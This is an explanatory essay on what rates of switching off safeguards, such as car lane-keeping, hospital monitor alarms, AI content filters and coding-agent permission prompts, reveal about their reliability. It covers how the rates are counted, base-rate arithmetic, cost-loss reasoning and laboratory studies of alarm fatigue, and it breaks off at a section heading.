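# What Rates of Switching Off AI Safeguards Reveal About Real-World Reliability

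## What it means to switch off a safeguard, and how the rate is counted

A safeguard is a function that warns, blocks or asks for approval to prevent harm. Examples include a lane-keeping system that steers a drifting car back, the alarm on a hospital monitor, and the prompt that appears before an AI program deletes a file. Most safeguards can be switched off with a button, a menu setting or a box marked "don't ask again", and carmakers, hospitals and software companies can often count how many people do this. The switch-off rate is the share of users, sessions or time for which a safeguard that could be on is off.

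Regulators have assumed that bad performance leads people to switch a safeguard off. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021), which sets the rules for emergency lane-keeping systems, requires only a warning, and no steering correction, when a car crosses a dashed line. Current technology can hardly tell whether a driver means to cross one, and the Commission feared that needless corrections "may prompt the driver to switch the system off". Inferring bad performance from a switch-off rate is much riskier, and it requires knowing what the users actually did and the total out of which they were counted.

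Most of the evidence comes from three settings. In cars, a lane-keeping system warns the driver when the car leaves its lane and can correct it by steering or by braking individual wheels. Intelligent speed assistance works out the speed limit from road signs or map data. It then alerts a driver who exceeds the limit, or tries to keep the car within it. The driver stays in charge. The deployer, the organisation that puts a system into use and sets its defaults, is the carmaker, though in Europe regulators make many of the choices.

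In hospitals, which are the deployers here, bedside monitors track measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and raise an alarm when a value crosses a limit. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* points out that the value may still be physiologically normal. Many alarms are caused by a loose electrode rather than a change in the patient. Prescribing software also raises alerts, for instance when a doctor orders a drug that clashes with another.

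AI companies use content filters to screen requests and answers for harmful material, and some let business customers loosen the filters or turn them off. Coding agents, which write programs and run commands on the user's computer, use permission prompts instead. The agent proposes a command and waits for the user to approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two alternatives to these prompts in the company's coding agent. In one mode, the agent acts without asking for permission. In "auto mode", a classifier, which is a model that sorts safe actions from risky ones, reviews the commands in the user's place.

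### What people do when they switch something off

The simplest way to switch off a safeguard is through a setting that persists. Someone turns the function off once and it stays off, perhaps for years and perhaps with a different driver, so one decision leads to many hours without protection.

European rules let drivers switch off lane-keeping and speed assistance, but both systems must come back on each time the car starts. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets this requirement for speed assistance. The lane-keeping rules also require at least two deliberate actions to switch off the full system, such as pressing a button and holding it. A driver who never wants a system on must switch it off on every trip, so twenty switch-offs in a fortnight may reflect a single unchanging preference. Hospital monitors reset much sooner. In the unit that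 *Patient Monitoring Alarms in an Intensive Care Unit* investigated, a pause suspends all alarms for up to three minutes so that staff can turn or examine a patient without setting them off. The study treats a pause as proper if staff end it before the time runs out, and it calculates the share of all pauses that are proper. Here switching off is part of using the safeguard well, so it is more useful to count whether staff switch the alarms back on.

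Many designs also allow partial settings. A European driver may be able to turn off the sound of the speed warning and keep the light, or mute a single warning. Medical engineers found such settings hard to define. According to Har-El's *Subclause 6.8*, an annotated online copy of the international standard for medical alarms, early drafts listed the possible states in tables with many columns. The committee could not agree on how to fill them in, and concluded that clinicians would never have remembered the distinctions anyway. It settled on four terms: audio off, audio paused, alarm off and alarm paused. "Audio" means that only the sound stops, "alarm" means that the visible signals stop as well, and a pause ends by itself.

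The difference can matter a great deal. *The Role of POCUS and Monitoring Systems during Emergency Pericardial Effusion* describes a case in a newborn intensive care unit where the button for silencing an alarm was next to the one for pausing all alarms. A nurse checking the infusion pumps meant to silence an alarm but paused them all by mistake. During the three-minute pause, the baby's heart began to fail, staff noticed too late, and he died. The unit later had the manufacturer shorten the pause to one minute.

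Someone who overrides a safeguard goes against one alert but leaves the safeguard on. For example, a doctor reads a warning about two drugs and prescribes both, perhaps because the patient has taken them together for years. If expert reviewers agree with the decision, it counts as an appropriate override. In cars, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that assist with steering and speed together, uses "driver override" for any temporary intervention through the brakes, accelerator, transmission or steering.

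A user can leave a permission system on but approve so much in advance that it hardly ever prompts them, which can have the same effect as switching it off. In Claude Code, a user who tires of prompts can write an allow-rule, a line in a settings file that names commands the agent may run without asking. A rule for one narrow command permits little, but a rule for any command that begins with "python" permits nearly everything, because a Python program can do almost anything the user's account can do. Anthropic regards such broad rules as essentially equivalent to allowing every command.

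Other people leave the alert on but stop paying attention to it. Some switch products instead. For example, a developer whose requests keep triggering a filter can move to a model without one. The switch-off rate of the product they leave may well fall, because the users who minded the safeguard most are no longer counted.

Writers often group these acts together. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, for example, describes caregivers who "disable, silence, and/or ignore the alarms" after too many false ones. This grouping is reasonable for describing alarm fatigue, the decline in people's response after many false or irrelevant alarms, but it doesn't work for counting because the acts leave different traces. An inspector can see that a setting is off. An override usually leaves a log entry and an allow-rule leaves a line in a file, but ignoring an alarm leaves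 nothing a machine could log.

Hospital alarm logs show why this rate is hard to count. In *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, staff had acknowledged or silenced fewer than one in five of 6,571 recorded alarms. The others were not necessarily ignored, because many alarms ended without anyone touching the monitor, and a log of button presses may not distinguish an alarm that stopped because a nurse refitted a sensor from one that stopped while nobody came. Logs can also include alarms that never sounded, and an analyst who counted those as ignored would wrongly blame staff for missing them. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors* explains that when several related alarm conditions occur at once, Philips monitors announce only the one with the highest priority, but the audit log can include the rest.

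### The two senses of "disengagement"

In ordinary speech, a driver who turns off lane-keeping has disengaged it, removing a protection the machine provides. In self-driving car testing, the same word means nearly the opposite, that a human has taken control from the machine.

California built a reporting system on this other sense. *Section 227.50* of the California Code of Regulations defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode, either because a failure in the technology was detected or because safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. Companies had to report who or what initiated each one (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger), describe the circumstances, and give the miles each car drove in autonomous mode every month. The test driver is the safeguard here, so a disengagement, which would be better called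 a "takeover", is the safeguard working.

Dividing the miles by the takeovers gives miles per disengagement, which people used as a reliability score. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, described a sharp decline at the company Nuro, from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, however, noted in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies, and that companies did not have to file them for cars operating under deployment permits rather than testing permits.

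California has since dropped the measure. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced in April that new rules would replace it with counts of system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it included precautionary and routine interventions. During testing, a takeover now counts as a system failure only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the car from reliably doing its part of the driving. The old definition also referred to failures and to what safety required, but "required" left a lot to the judgement of the driver and the company filing the report, and a company that told its drivers to take over early could look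 worse as a result.

Switch-off rates have the same problem, because they also depend on both how a device behaves and how cautious or impatient its user is. The UNECE rules give "driver disengagement" a third meaning, which is that the system has determined that the driver is currently unable to supervise it and step in.

### Reliability in use

Engineers can describe a safeguard's performance without counting how often people switch it off. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous events that the safeguard catches. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that set it off. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that indicate a real danger, and it depends partly on how rare the danger is. A smoke detector that sounds at every fire and every time someone makes toast has perfect sensitivity but, in most kitchens, a very low positive predictive value.

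All of these depend on what counts as a real danger. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method* calls a hospital alarm "actionable" only if staff intervene within a certain time to counter the patient's deterioration. Checking on the patient, moving a sensor or changing the alarm limit does not count. By that standard, a monitor can report a low oxygen reading accurately and the alarm can still be non-actionable because the patient needed no treatment. Counting every accurate reading as a true alarm would give a higher positive predictive value for the same machine on the same ward.

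Permission prompts don't fit this scheme well because they rely on the user to recognise a dangerous command and refuse it. The approval rate, the share of an agent's requests that the user accepts, is therefore not a miss rate. If nearly all the commands are harmless, a careful user will approve nearly all of them, and so will a user who has stopped reading. Telling them apart requires knowing how each responds to a dangerous request. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but still takes its 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click by reflex.

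Reliability in use is how well a safeguard prevents harm among the people who have it, given how they use it and whether they switch it off. The safeguard has to be on when danger arises and has to detect it, and if it only warns or asks, a person has to respond. Sensitivity measures only detection. Suppose a system catches 95% of dangers when it is on, but is off for half of them. It then catches fewer than half overall, which a bench test of the device would not show.

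### One month, three rates

A hypothetical example shows how much the rate depends on the unit being counted. A company has 100 users, each of whom starts 50 one-hour sessions in a month, for a total of 5,000 sessions and 5,000 hours. Forty users never turn the safeguard off. Fifty turn it off in 10 sessions each, for 12 minutes at a time. The other ten turn it off in every session, for 36 minutes.

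| Rate | What is off | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever switched off | 60 users, at least once | 100 users | 60% |
| Sessions off | 1,000 sessions, for at least part of the hour | 5,000 sessions | 20% |
| Time off | 400 hours | 5,000 hours | 8% |

The occasional users and the ten regulars each account for 500 of the 1,000 sessions. The occasional users account for 100 of the 400 hours, and the regulars account for the other 300.

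Any of the three results could be reported as "the switch-off rate". A critic could write that 60% of users turn the protection off, the company could reply that it was on 92% of the time, and both would be correct. The user figure also depends on how long the count runs. It can rise but never fall, because anyone who switches the protection off once is counted permanently, while the time figure stays at 8% if habits do not change. None of the three shows that ten people account for three-quarters of the unprotected hours, which is probably what a deployer would most like to know.

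Real figures vary in the same way. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, while 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. These two figures differ in the acts counted as well as the units. *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), reports that 59% of the truck drivers surveyed do not use their assistance systems continuously, and that nearly one in five of the same group switch them off frequently.

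The rate can also be counted per machine, by checking each one's settings at a single moment. For *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, checked nearly 2,400 cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service. They found lane departure systems on in 87% of the cars, but that figure includes the 11% where only the warning was enabled and not the steering correction. A single check works for settings that last, but it would show almost nothing about how often drivers switch off the system in a car built to the European rules, because starting the engine turns it back on.

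The European Commission requires carmakers to report the ratio of driving time, or of distance, with speed assistance switched on and off, separately for each type of warning and for speed control. They must also report how much driving takes place within and over the limit the system has detected, and the average time before a driver switches the system off. This last figure is useful because a driver who switches the system off ten seconds after every start has decided to do so beforehand, whereas one who does so after twenty minutes has more likely reacted to something on the road. The choice between time and distance is less helpful. An hour on the motorway covers several times the distance of an hour in town, so a system that drivers switch off mainly on motorways will look worse by the kilometre than by the hour.

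The denominator can also mislead if it includes people who cannot switch the safeguard off. IIHS notes that drivers of many current cars cannot disable front crash prevention, so a high share of these systems being on is weak evidence that drivers like them. In hospitals, the decision may not be the clinician's. Har-El's *Global indefinite ALARM SIGNAL inactivation states* reproduces the rule that only the responsible organisation may enable an indefinite off setting for all of a monitor's patient alarms, and that such a monitor must also give a reminder signal. If no nurse on a ward ever uses that setting, it may be because the organisation has not enabled it.

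Counting a safeguard as on can also overstate the protection it gives. The UNECE rules count an assistance system as on while it is in stand-by, even when conditions are outside its limits and it cannot help. Europe's lane-keeping rules require lane departure warnings only between 65 and 130 km/h, so a system may be on all day in town traffic without being able to give one.

Harm depends on whether the safeguard was on when it was needed. Coverage measures this as the share of dangerous situations, rather than of users or hours, in which the safeguard was on. Suppose the 100 invented users met 50 dangerous situations in their month, 20 of them during the 400 hours when the safeguard was off. Coverage would then be 60%, although the safeguard was on 92% of the time. If all 50 had occurred in the other 4,600 hours, coverage would have been 100%, with the same three switch-off rates.

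## Why a user may switch off a safeguard that works

A device can catch nearly every danger, react to only a small share of harmless events, and still produce alarms that are almost all false. This happens when the danger is rare, as with car crashes and cardiac arrests. Someone who switches off such a device may be judging their own situation correctly, so a high switch-off rate does not necessarily mean the device detects danger poorly.

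### How a good detector produces mostly false alarms

The share of alarms that are real depends on the device and where it is. Let s be the device's sensitivity, f its false alarm rate, and p the base rate, which is the share of situations there that are dangerous.

A real alarm requires a dangerous situation that the device detects, so real alarms occur in a fraction sp of all situations. A false alarm requires a harmless situation and a mistaken reaction, so false alarms occur in a fraction f(1 − p). Dividing the real alarms by all alarms gives the positive predictive value (PPV):

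PPV = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a device has s = 0.99 and f = 0.05, and one situation in a thousand is dangerous (p = 0.001). Out of 100,000 situations, 100 are dangerous, and the device catches 99 of them. It also fires in 5% of the 99,900 harmless situations, which adds 4,995 false alarms. Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms, or about 2%, are real.

If the same device is used in a setting where one situation in ten is dangerous, it gives 9,900 real alarms and 4,500 false ones out of 100,000 situations, so about 69% of its alarms are real. People in the first setting would probably call the device useless and people in the second would call it good, even though the device is the same.

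*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), which applies the same formula to systems that flag individuals as suspects, calls this the "base-rate trap". Designers of car safety systems have known about it for decades. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) pointed out that although engineers had developed sensitive systems with low false alarm rates, only a small proportion of the alarms would come before a real collision, because collisions are so rare.

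Making the device more sensitive hardly helps. If it caught all 100 dangers instead of 99, the PPV would still be about 2%. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth, from 0.05 to 0.005, would raise the PPV to 17%. But designers can rarely set sensitivity and the false alarm rate separately, because both depend on a threshold, the amount of evidence the device needs before it fires. Lowering the threshold catches more dangers but also causes more false alarms. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), note that designers usually try to minimise misses, so most warning devices are prone to false alarms.

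A device that makes a new judgement every few moments can give many false alarms even when its false alarm rate is low. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that uses sound to warn drivers of hidden hazards. When its designers allowed false alarm rates of 1%, 2% and 5%, it gave 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving. Even the lowest figure is nearly one false alarm a minute, though all three are rough because they come from only about six minutes of hazard-free recordings.

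### When it is worth keeping a safeguard on

A device with a PPV of 2% can still be worth using. Most people would put up with about 50 false alarms to avoid one death, but few would do so to avoid one spelling mistake. The choice also depends on the loss L that the user would bear if the danger ran its course, the burden c of handling one alarm, including the interruption, and the chance r that heeding a real alarm averts the loss.

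Each alarm costs the user c. On average it saves them PPV × r × L, because the alarm has to be real and heeding it has to work. The user gains by keeping the safeguard on if the average saving is larger than the cost, which gives the rule:

keep it on if L/c > 1/(PPV × r)

In the place where danger is rare, and with r = 1, keeping the device on is worthwhile only if the loss would be more than 51 times as bad as dealing with an alarm. If an alarm takes ten seconds to deal with, the loss must be worse than losing about eight and a half minutes. In the more dangerous place, the loss needs to be only about one and a half times as bad as dealing with an alarm.

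Although a crash is far worse than losing eight minutes, the rule does not always favor keeping a collision warning on, because r can be very small. A correct alarm changes nothing if the driver is already braking or if it comes too late. *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* (2021) gives an example with three alarms, two of them correct. The usual calculation gives a PPV of 67%, but only one alarm is useful. If a driver would have noticed 99 out of 100 hazards anyway, r is at most 0.01, and the warning is worth keeping on only if the loss is over 5,000 times as bad as an alarm. Drivers who overrate their own attention will underrate r, and may switch off a warning that they need.

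Weather forecasters use a similar rule, the cost-loss rule, under which a precaution is worth taking when the probability of bad weather exceeds its cost divided by the loss it would prevent. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to the fable. It supposes that six villagers each lose an hour, worth $10, when they answer the boy's call, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. The cost is then a tenth of the loss, so the boy should call whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf, and the villagers should come even if as many as nine calls in ten are false. By this rule the villagers made the mistake, rather than the boy, because they gave up when only about two-thirds of his calls had been false.

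Roulston and Smith then ask what a forecaster should do if people stop responding as the share of false warnings grows. In their simplest version, the probability of bad weather is equally likely to take any value, and the share of people who respond equals the threshold probability at which the forecaster issues warnings. If precautions cost very little compared with the loss, the standard rule is to warn at almost any sign of danger. When the calculation accounts for people ignoring warnings, the best threshold rises to about 58%. A designer who sets a low threshold to avoid misses may therefore protect people less, because some will stop acting on the warnings.

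The keep-it-on rule is a simplified model that assumes users know all these quantities, every alarm is equally burdensome, and a small chance of a large loss matters no more than the average loss it implies. Real users depart from these assumptions. According to *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), people may not realise they can choose whether to use the automation, and they may misjudge what each option is worth. How burdensome a false alarm is also depends on whether it makes sense to the person who hears it. In the driving-simulator study *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (2007), Lees and Lee found that random alarms reduced drivers' trust, while unnecessary alarms with an understandable cause increased it.

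### Compliance, reliance and missed dangers

A warning device gives information both when it sounds an alarm and when it is silent. Joachim Meyer suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that people trust the alarm and the silence separately, and he developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is acting on an alarm as though the danger were real. Reliance is taking no precautions as long as the device is silent. A nurse who goes to the bedside when the monitor sounds is complying, and one who stays away because it is quiet is relying on it.

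False alarms seem to reduce both compliance and reliance, although in theory compliance should depend on the PPV and reliance on the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silent situations that are safe. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler found in a laboratory task that people stopped relying on the device's all-clear signal when too many of its alarms were false.

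The user often has other information too, such as a view of the road, and Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, set out how the two should combine. The formula comes from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. What the user sees is some number of times likelier if there is danger than if there is none, and the user should act when that number exceeds

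((1 − P)/P) × (cost of acting needlessly / gain from acting on a real danger)

Here P is the probability of danger before the user looks. Without a device, P is the base rate; after an alarm, it is the PPV; and after silence, it is the small chance that the device has missed a danger.

Suppose danger is as rare as in the first example, the loss is 100 times the cost of acting, and acting always prevents the loss. Without the device, the user should act only if what they see is at least about ten times as likely in danger as in safety. After an alarm, they should act unless what they see favours safety by about two to one. After silence, they should act only if it favours danger by more than 900 to one. If what they see favours neither, the formula gives the same result as the keep-it-on rule.

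So a driver who sees an empty road after an alarm can reasonably ignore the alarm, and if checking takes only a glance, keeping the device on is little trouble. The formula also shows how much a user may come to rely on the absence of an alarm, which makes missed dangers serious.

Yet misses barely affect what the user experiences. Suppose the device deteriorates until it catches only half of all dangers, while its false alarm rate stays at 5%. In 100,000 situations it now misses 50 dangers instead of one, but the number of alarms falls only from 5,094 to 5,045, and the NPV from 99.999% to 99.95%. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, suggest that people can form a fair picture of the PPV and NPV from experience, but not of the sensitivity and false alarm rate behind them. Few people would notice a change this small, so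 users are unlikely to act on it, even though under the keep-it-on rule the deterioration should roughly double the loss needed to justify the device, from 51 to 101 times the loss from an alarm.

A broken safeguard that never fires takes none of its users' time, so they have no reason to switch it off, and a deployer who judged it by its switch-off rate would think it perfect. A high alarm threshold has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose a second device catches only 50 of the 100 dangers but has a false alarm rate of just 0.1%. A third of its alarms are real, so acting on them is worthwhile if the loss from a danger is more than three times the cost of acting on an alarm. Someone whose loss is 20 times the cost would rightly keep this device and switch off the one that catches 99 dangers, but their choice would not show that the second device catches more.

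In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley define four terms for how people deal with automation. "Use" is voluntarily switching automation on or off. "Misuse" is relying on it so much that people stop monitoring it properly, and does not imply malice. "Disuse" is neglecting it or using it too little. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how this will affect people's performance. Parasuraman and Riley write that disuse commonly results from false alarms, often because designers ignored the base rate when they traded off false alarms against misses.

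A switch-off rate can reflect disuse, but also sensible decisions by people for whom the safeguard is not worth the trouble. Misuse lowers the rate and makes it look better, because a driver who trusts lane-keeping enough to read messages at the wheel will leave it on.

### One rate, several explanations

The keep-it-on rule has six unknowns (s, f, p, r, L and c), and no calculation can recover them all from a single switch-off rate. The table shows four invented safeguards for which the rule gives almost the same result.

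| Safeguard | s | f | p | r | Loss needed, as a multiple of the cost of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original device | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 1 | 51 |
| A tenth of the false alarm rate, in a place ten times safer | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 1 | 52 |
| Half the false alarm rate, but half of all dangers missed | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.001 | 1 | 51 |
| A tenth of the false alarm rate, but alarms that seldom help | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 50 |

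If the same people used all four devices and followed the rule, the switch-off rates would be nearly identical, even though one device misses half of all dangers and the other three each miss 1%. The remedies would also differ. The device in the last row needs earlier warnings, or warnings about things users have not already noticed. Further work on its false alarms would achieve less.

Users and their costs also vary. If a carmaker makes a warning chime twice as unpleasant, the cost per alarm, c, may double. Drivers whose loss was 80 times that cost will then have a loss only 40 times as large, and they will switch off the device even though its detection has not changed. A worker whose employer punishes delay bears a higher cost per alarm than a colleague with time to spare.

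The base rate can also depend on the user. *Why better operators receive worse warnings* (Meyer and Bitan, 2002) points out that skilled operators prevent many of the events that should set off a warning, which lowers the predictive value of the warnings they receive. In the example above, if a driver got into dangerous situations half as often as average, only 1% of alarms would be real, and the loss would have to be 102 times the cost. A high switch-off rate among the most experienced users may therefore reflect their skill, although overconfidence would produce the same figure.

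Improving a safeguard may not change how often users switch it off. Suppose engineers halve the original device's false alarm rate. The loss needed to justify leaving it on falls from 51 to about 26 times the cost, which changes the decision only for users whose potential loss is between those two figures. If the users are surgeons for whom a mistake would be catastrophic, or hobbyists for whom it would hardly matter, few of them will be in that range.

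### When the harm falls on other people

L is the loss the user would bear, which is often a small part of the total loss. A driver who drifts out of lane may hit someone else. When a doctor overrides a drug alert, any harm from the drug falls on the patient. The gap between the user's loss and the total is probably widest for AI content filters. A developer who runs a model with its filter off avoids wrongly blocked requests and customer complaints, while a dangerous answer may harm people who have never heard of the product.

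Suppose each danger that gets through does as much harm as handling 1,000 alarms, and the user's share of that harm is equivalent to handling only 20. With the original device and r = 1, a user who follows the rule correctly will switch it off. Over 100,000 situations, this saves the user the equivalent of handling about 3,100 alarms, even after subtracting their share of the extra harm. The overall result is still very bad, because other people suffer extra harm equivalent to handling about 97,000 alarms.

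Some users of content filters want the material that the filter blocks, so they see even a correct block as a drawback. The better the filter detects this material, the more reason they have to turn it off or find a model without one. An improvement in sensitivity could therefore raise the switch-off rate.

People have less reason to be cautious when others bear the losses, as in online banking. Herley (2009) reported in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that American banks absorbed almost all of their customers' losses from online fraud, and that federal rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if they reported the loss within two days. Customers therefore had little to gain from extra precautions.

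The users of a safeguard, rather than the company that deploys it, lose time to its alarms. Herley calculated that one minute a day from every adult American internet user was worth $15.9 billion a year, at twice the minimum wage, and argued that the people who write security advice treat this time as free. A company that may be blamed for a missed danger, and loses nothing from a false alarm, has good reason to set its safeguard's threshold too low. Some of the people who switch the safeguard off are correcting for that low threshold.

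### The case for taking the rate seriously

Herley also makes a strong argument for trusting what users do. Herley argued that users were right to reject much security advice, although experts had long blamed this on laziness or ignorance. A precaution is worthwhile only if its burden is less than the reduction in risk multiplied by the harm. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, then even advice that prevented every attack would have to take less than one second a day to be worthwhile.

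Much of the advice failed this test. Herley estimated that scams that lure people to fake websites caught 0.37% of users a year, which, at ten hours lost per victim, averages about two minutes per user. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long as users lose to the scams. In his account, experts went wrong by thinking about the worst case, while users responded to what usually happens. People also seem to notice how often a warning is right. Manzey and colleagues report that in a laboratory study by Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), participants mostly responded quickly when 39% or more of the warnings were real, but slowly when only 25% were.

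One weakness of the argument is that people learn very little from rare harms. Someone who uses the original device in ten situations a day will hear a false alarm about every two days and meet a real danger about once in a hundred days. They will quickly learn that the alarms are mostly false, but they will learn slowly, if at all, how much harm the device has prevented, because a day with a prevented accident looks much like any other. Herley admits that nobody had good data on how often most attacks succeed. This gives the experts less reason for confidence, but it also makes it hard to know that the users were right.

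A safeguard can be useful because it deters attacks, even when every alarm that users see is false. Browsers display certificate warnings when a website cannot properly prove its identity. As far as Herley could determine in 2009, practically all of these warnings were false positives, and there was no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm. Fraudulent sites avoided the warnings by using no certificate at all, or occasionally a valid one. Herley still accepted that the web needed certificates. If every user switched the warnings off, attackers could presumably use false certificates freely.

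Changes in the rate are more informative than its level. Users rely on a safeguard in thousands of situations that no test covers, such as an unusual road layout or a patient with a rare combination of illnesses. Suppose a carmaker updates its lane-keeping software, and the share of drivers who switch it off rises from 10% to 20% within a month. If nothing else has changed, the update has almost certainly made the system more annoying or less helpful, and the carmaker can learn this without waiting for crashes. If the rise is confined to one region or car model, that would also help the carmaker narrow down the cause.

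It is hard to make sure that nothing else has changed. The people counted must be the same before and after, since new buyers may have different habits and the most irritated users may have left. The situations must be similar too. An update released in November will coincide with worse weather, which changes the base rate. The update must not have altered the sound of the warning or moved the off button, since either could change how much an alarm bothers users or how much effort it takes to avoid one. News of a fatal accident during the same month could change how large users think the loss would be.

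Releasing the update to a random half of users first would deal with most of these problems, because weather and news would affect both halves equally. But settings persist, so someone who switched the safeguard off a year ago won't experience the improved version. A deployer therefore learns more by counting new switch-offs among people who still have it on, after giving them time to notice a difference.

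Even if an update is released at random, the base rate of real danger will change if the safeguard changes how people behave. An update that leads drivers to keep to their lane will leave fewer real dangers to warn about, so a larger share of the remaining alarms will be false. The system's success may therefore lead more drivers to switch it off.

When the switch-off rate falls, engineers need to check separately for missed dangers, for example by staging dangerous situations on a test track. They can reduce false alarms by improving the detector or by raising its alarm threshold, which can make it miss more dangers. Drivers will welcome the quieter car in both cases.

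## Laboratory tests of how people respond to false alarms and repeated prompts

The keep-it-on rule describes what a well-informed user should do with an unreliable safeguard. Psychologists study what people actually do by giving them alarms whose reliability the experimenter controls. Because the experimenter knows which alarms are real, they can distinguish false alarms that people sensibly ignored from dangers that people missed, which hospitals and carmakers can rarely do.

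### How many alarms people ignore

Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984) reports experiments on the "false alarm effect", the credibility that a warning loses when the threat does not arrive. Participants expected a shock after three warnings, A, B and C, and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as warning A began, although they could have waited until well into warning C. If people also act this early outside the laboratory, a chime that grows louder may prompt few more people to act, because most of those who will act have already done so.

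In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The alarms also varied in urgency, from a green light with a mild cockpit sound to a red light with an urgent one. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate that the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to nearly all of them or nearly none. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, a dissertation by Bliss (1993), appears to describe the same experiment and reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

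Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. If a share q of alarms are true and someone responds to a share q of them at random, they will make the right choice in q² + (1 − q)² of cases. With q = 0.25 this is 62.5%, whereas someone who ignored every alarm would be right 75% of the time. If a missed danger would do great harm, ignoring every alarm would be disastrous, and it is better to respond to them all. Under the keep-it-on rule, responding to alarms that are 25% true is worthwhile if the loss from a missed danger is more than four times the loss from responding, and this applies equally to every alarm.

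Switch-off rates also don't capture matching. When 25% of alarms are true, a person who matches leaves the device on but acts on only about a quarter of the real alarms. A deployer would count this person as protected, but they are no safer than someone who responds to every alarm but keeps the device off three-quarters of the time.

People don't always match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true. In the first of four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 56 students worked in a simulated chemical plant, where they did arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm flagged containers of faulty product. The alarm had the same sensitivity (80%) and false alarm rate (40%) for everyone. The researchers changed only the share of containers that were faulty, from about 5% to about 80%, which raised the share of alarms that were true (the positive predictive value) from 10% to 90%.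 Among the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. Of the 21 whose alarms were mostly true, 16 responded to nearly all. Students therefore treated the same alarm very differently depending on how common faulty containers were, as the base-rate calculation would suggest.

### False alarms against misses

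Designers who set an alarm's threshold have to decide whether false alarms or misses will be more common. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) compared the damage each does in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, the technical report version of a 2007 journal article. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 scored 30-second trials.

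One group had no aid. The other three had an aid that said "one" to announce a failure, and the researchers told these groups whether it was reliable and, if not, which kind of mistake it made.

| Aid | Failures announced, out of 40 | False alarms in the other 40 trials | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 1.91 seconds |
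| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 0.88 seconds |

Both faulty aids were right in 48 of the 80 trials, but the false alarms did more harm. Students who had heard many of them took 1.69 seconds to respond even to a true alarm, compared with 0.37 seconds in the group whose aid never gave a false one. They were probably checking the gauge first, but they still reported a failure after 35% of the false alarms. The students whose aid often missed failures overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed.

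The students with the aid prone to false alarms were also slower and less accurate than those with no aid. They would probably have done better if they had been able to switch it off. The aid prone to misses made no significant difference.

Dixon and colleagues also looked at how well people steered before any alarm had sounded. The group with frequent false alarms steered worse than the group with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were watching the gauge even when their aid was silent. They had no need to, because the aid announced every failure. This agrees with Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler's finding that false alarms also make people rely less on silence. Manzey and colleagues found no such effect, but they had not designed their experiments to detect it, so the question is still open.

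These results are weak grounds for raising an alarm's threshold. Failures were very common, the gauge showed every failure that the aid missed, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether the student was right. Someone relying on a real safeguard may have no gauge and may not learn of a miss until it has caused harm. The experiment shows that people can compensate for misses when they know about them and can see the danger for themselves.

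### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

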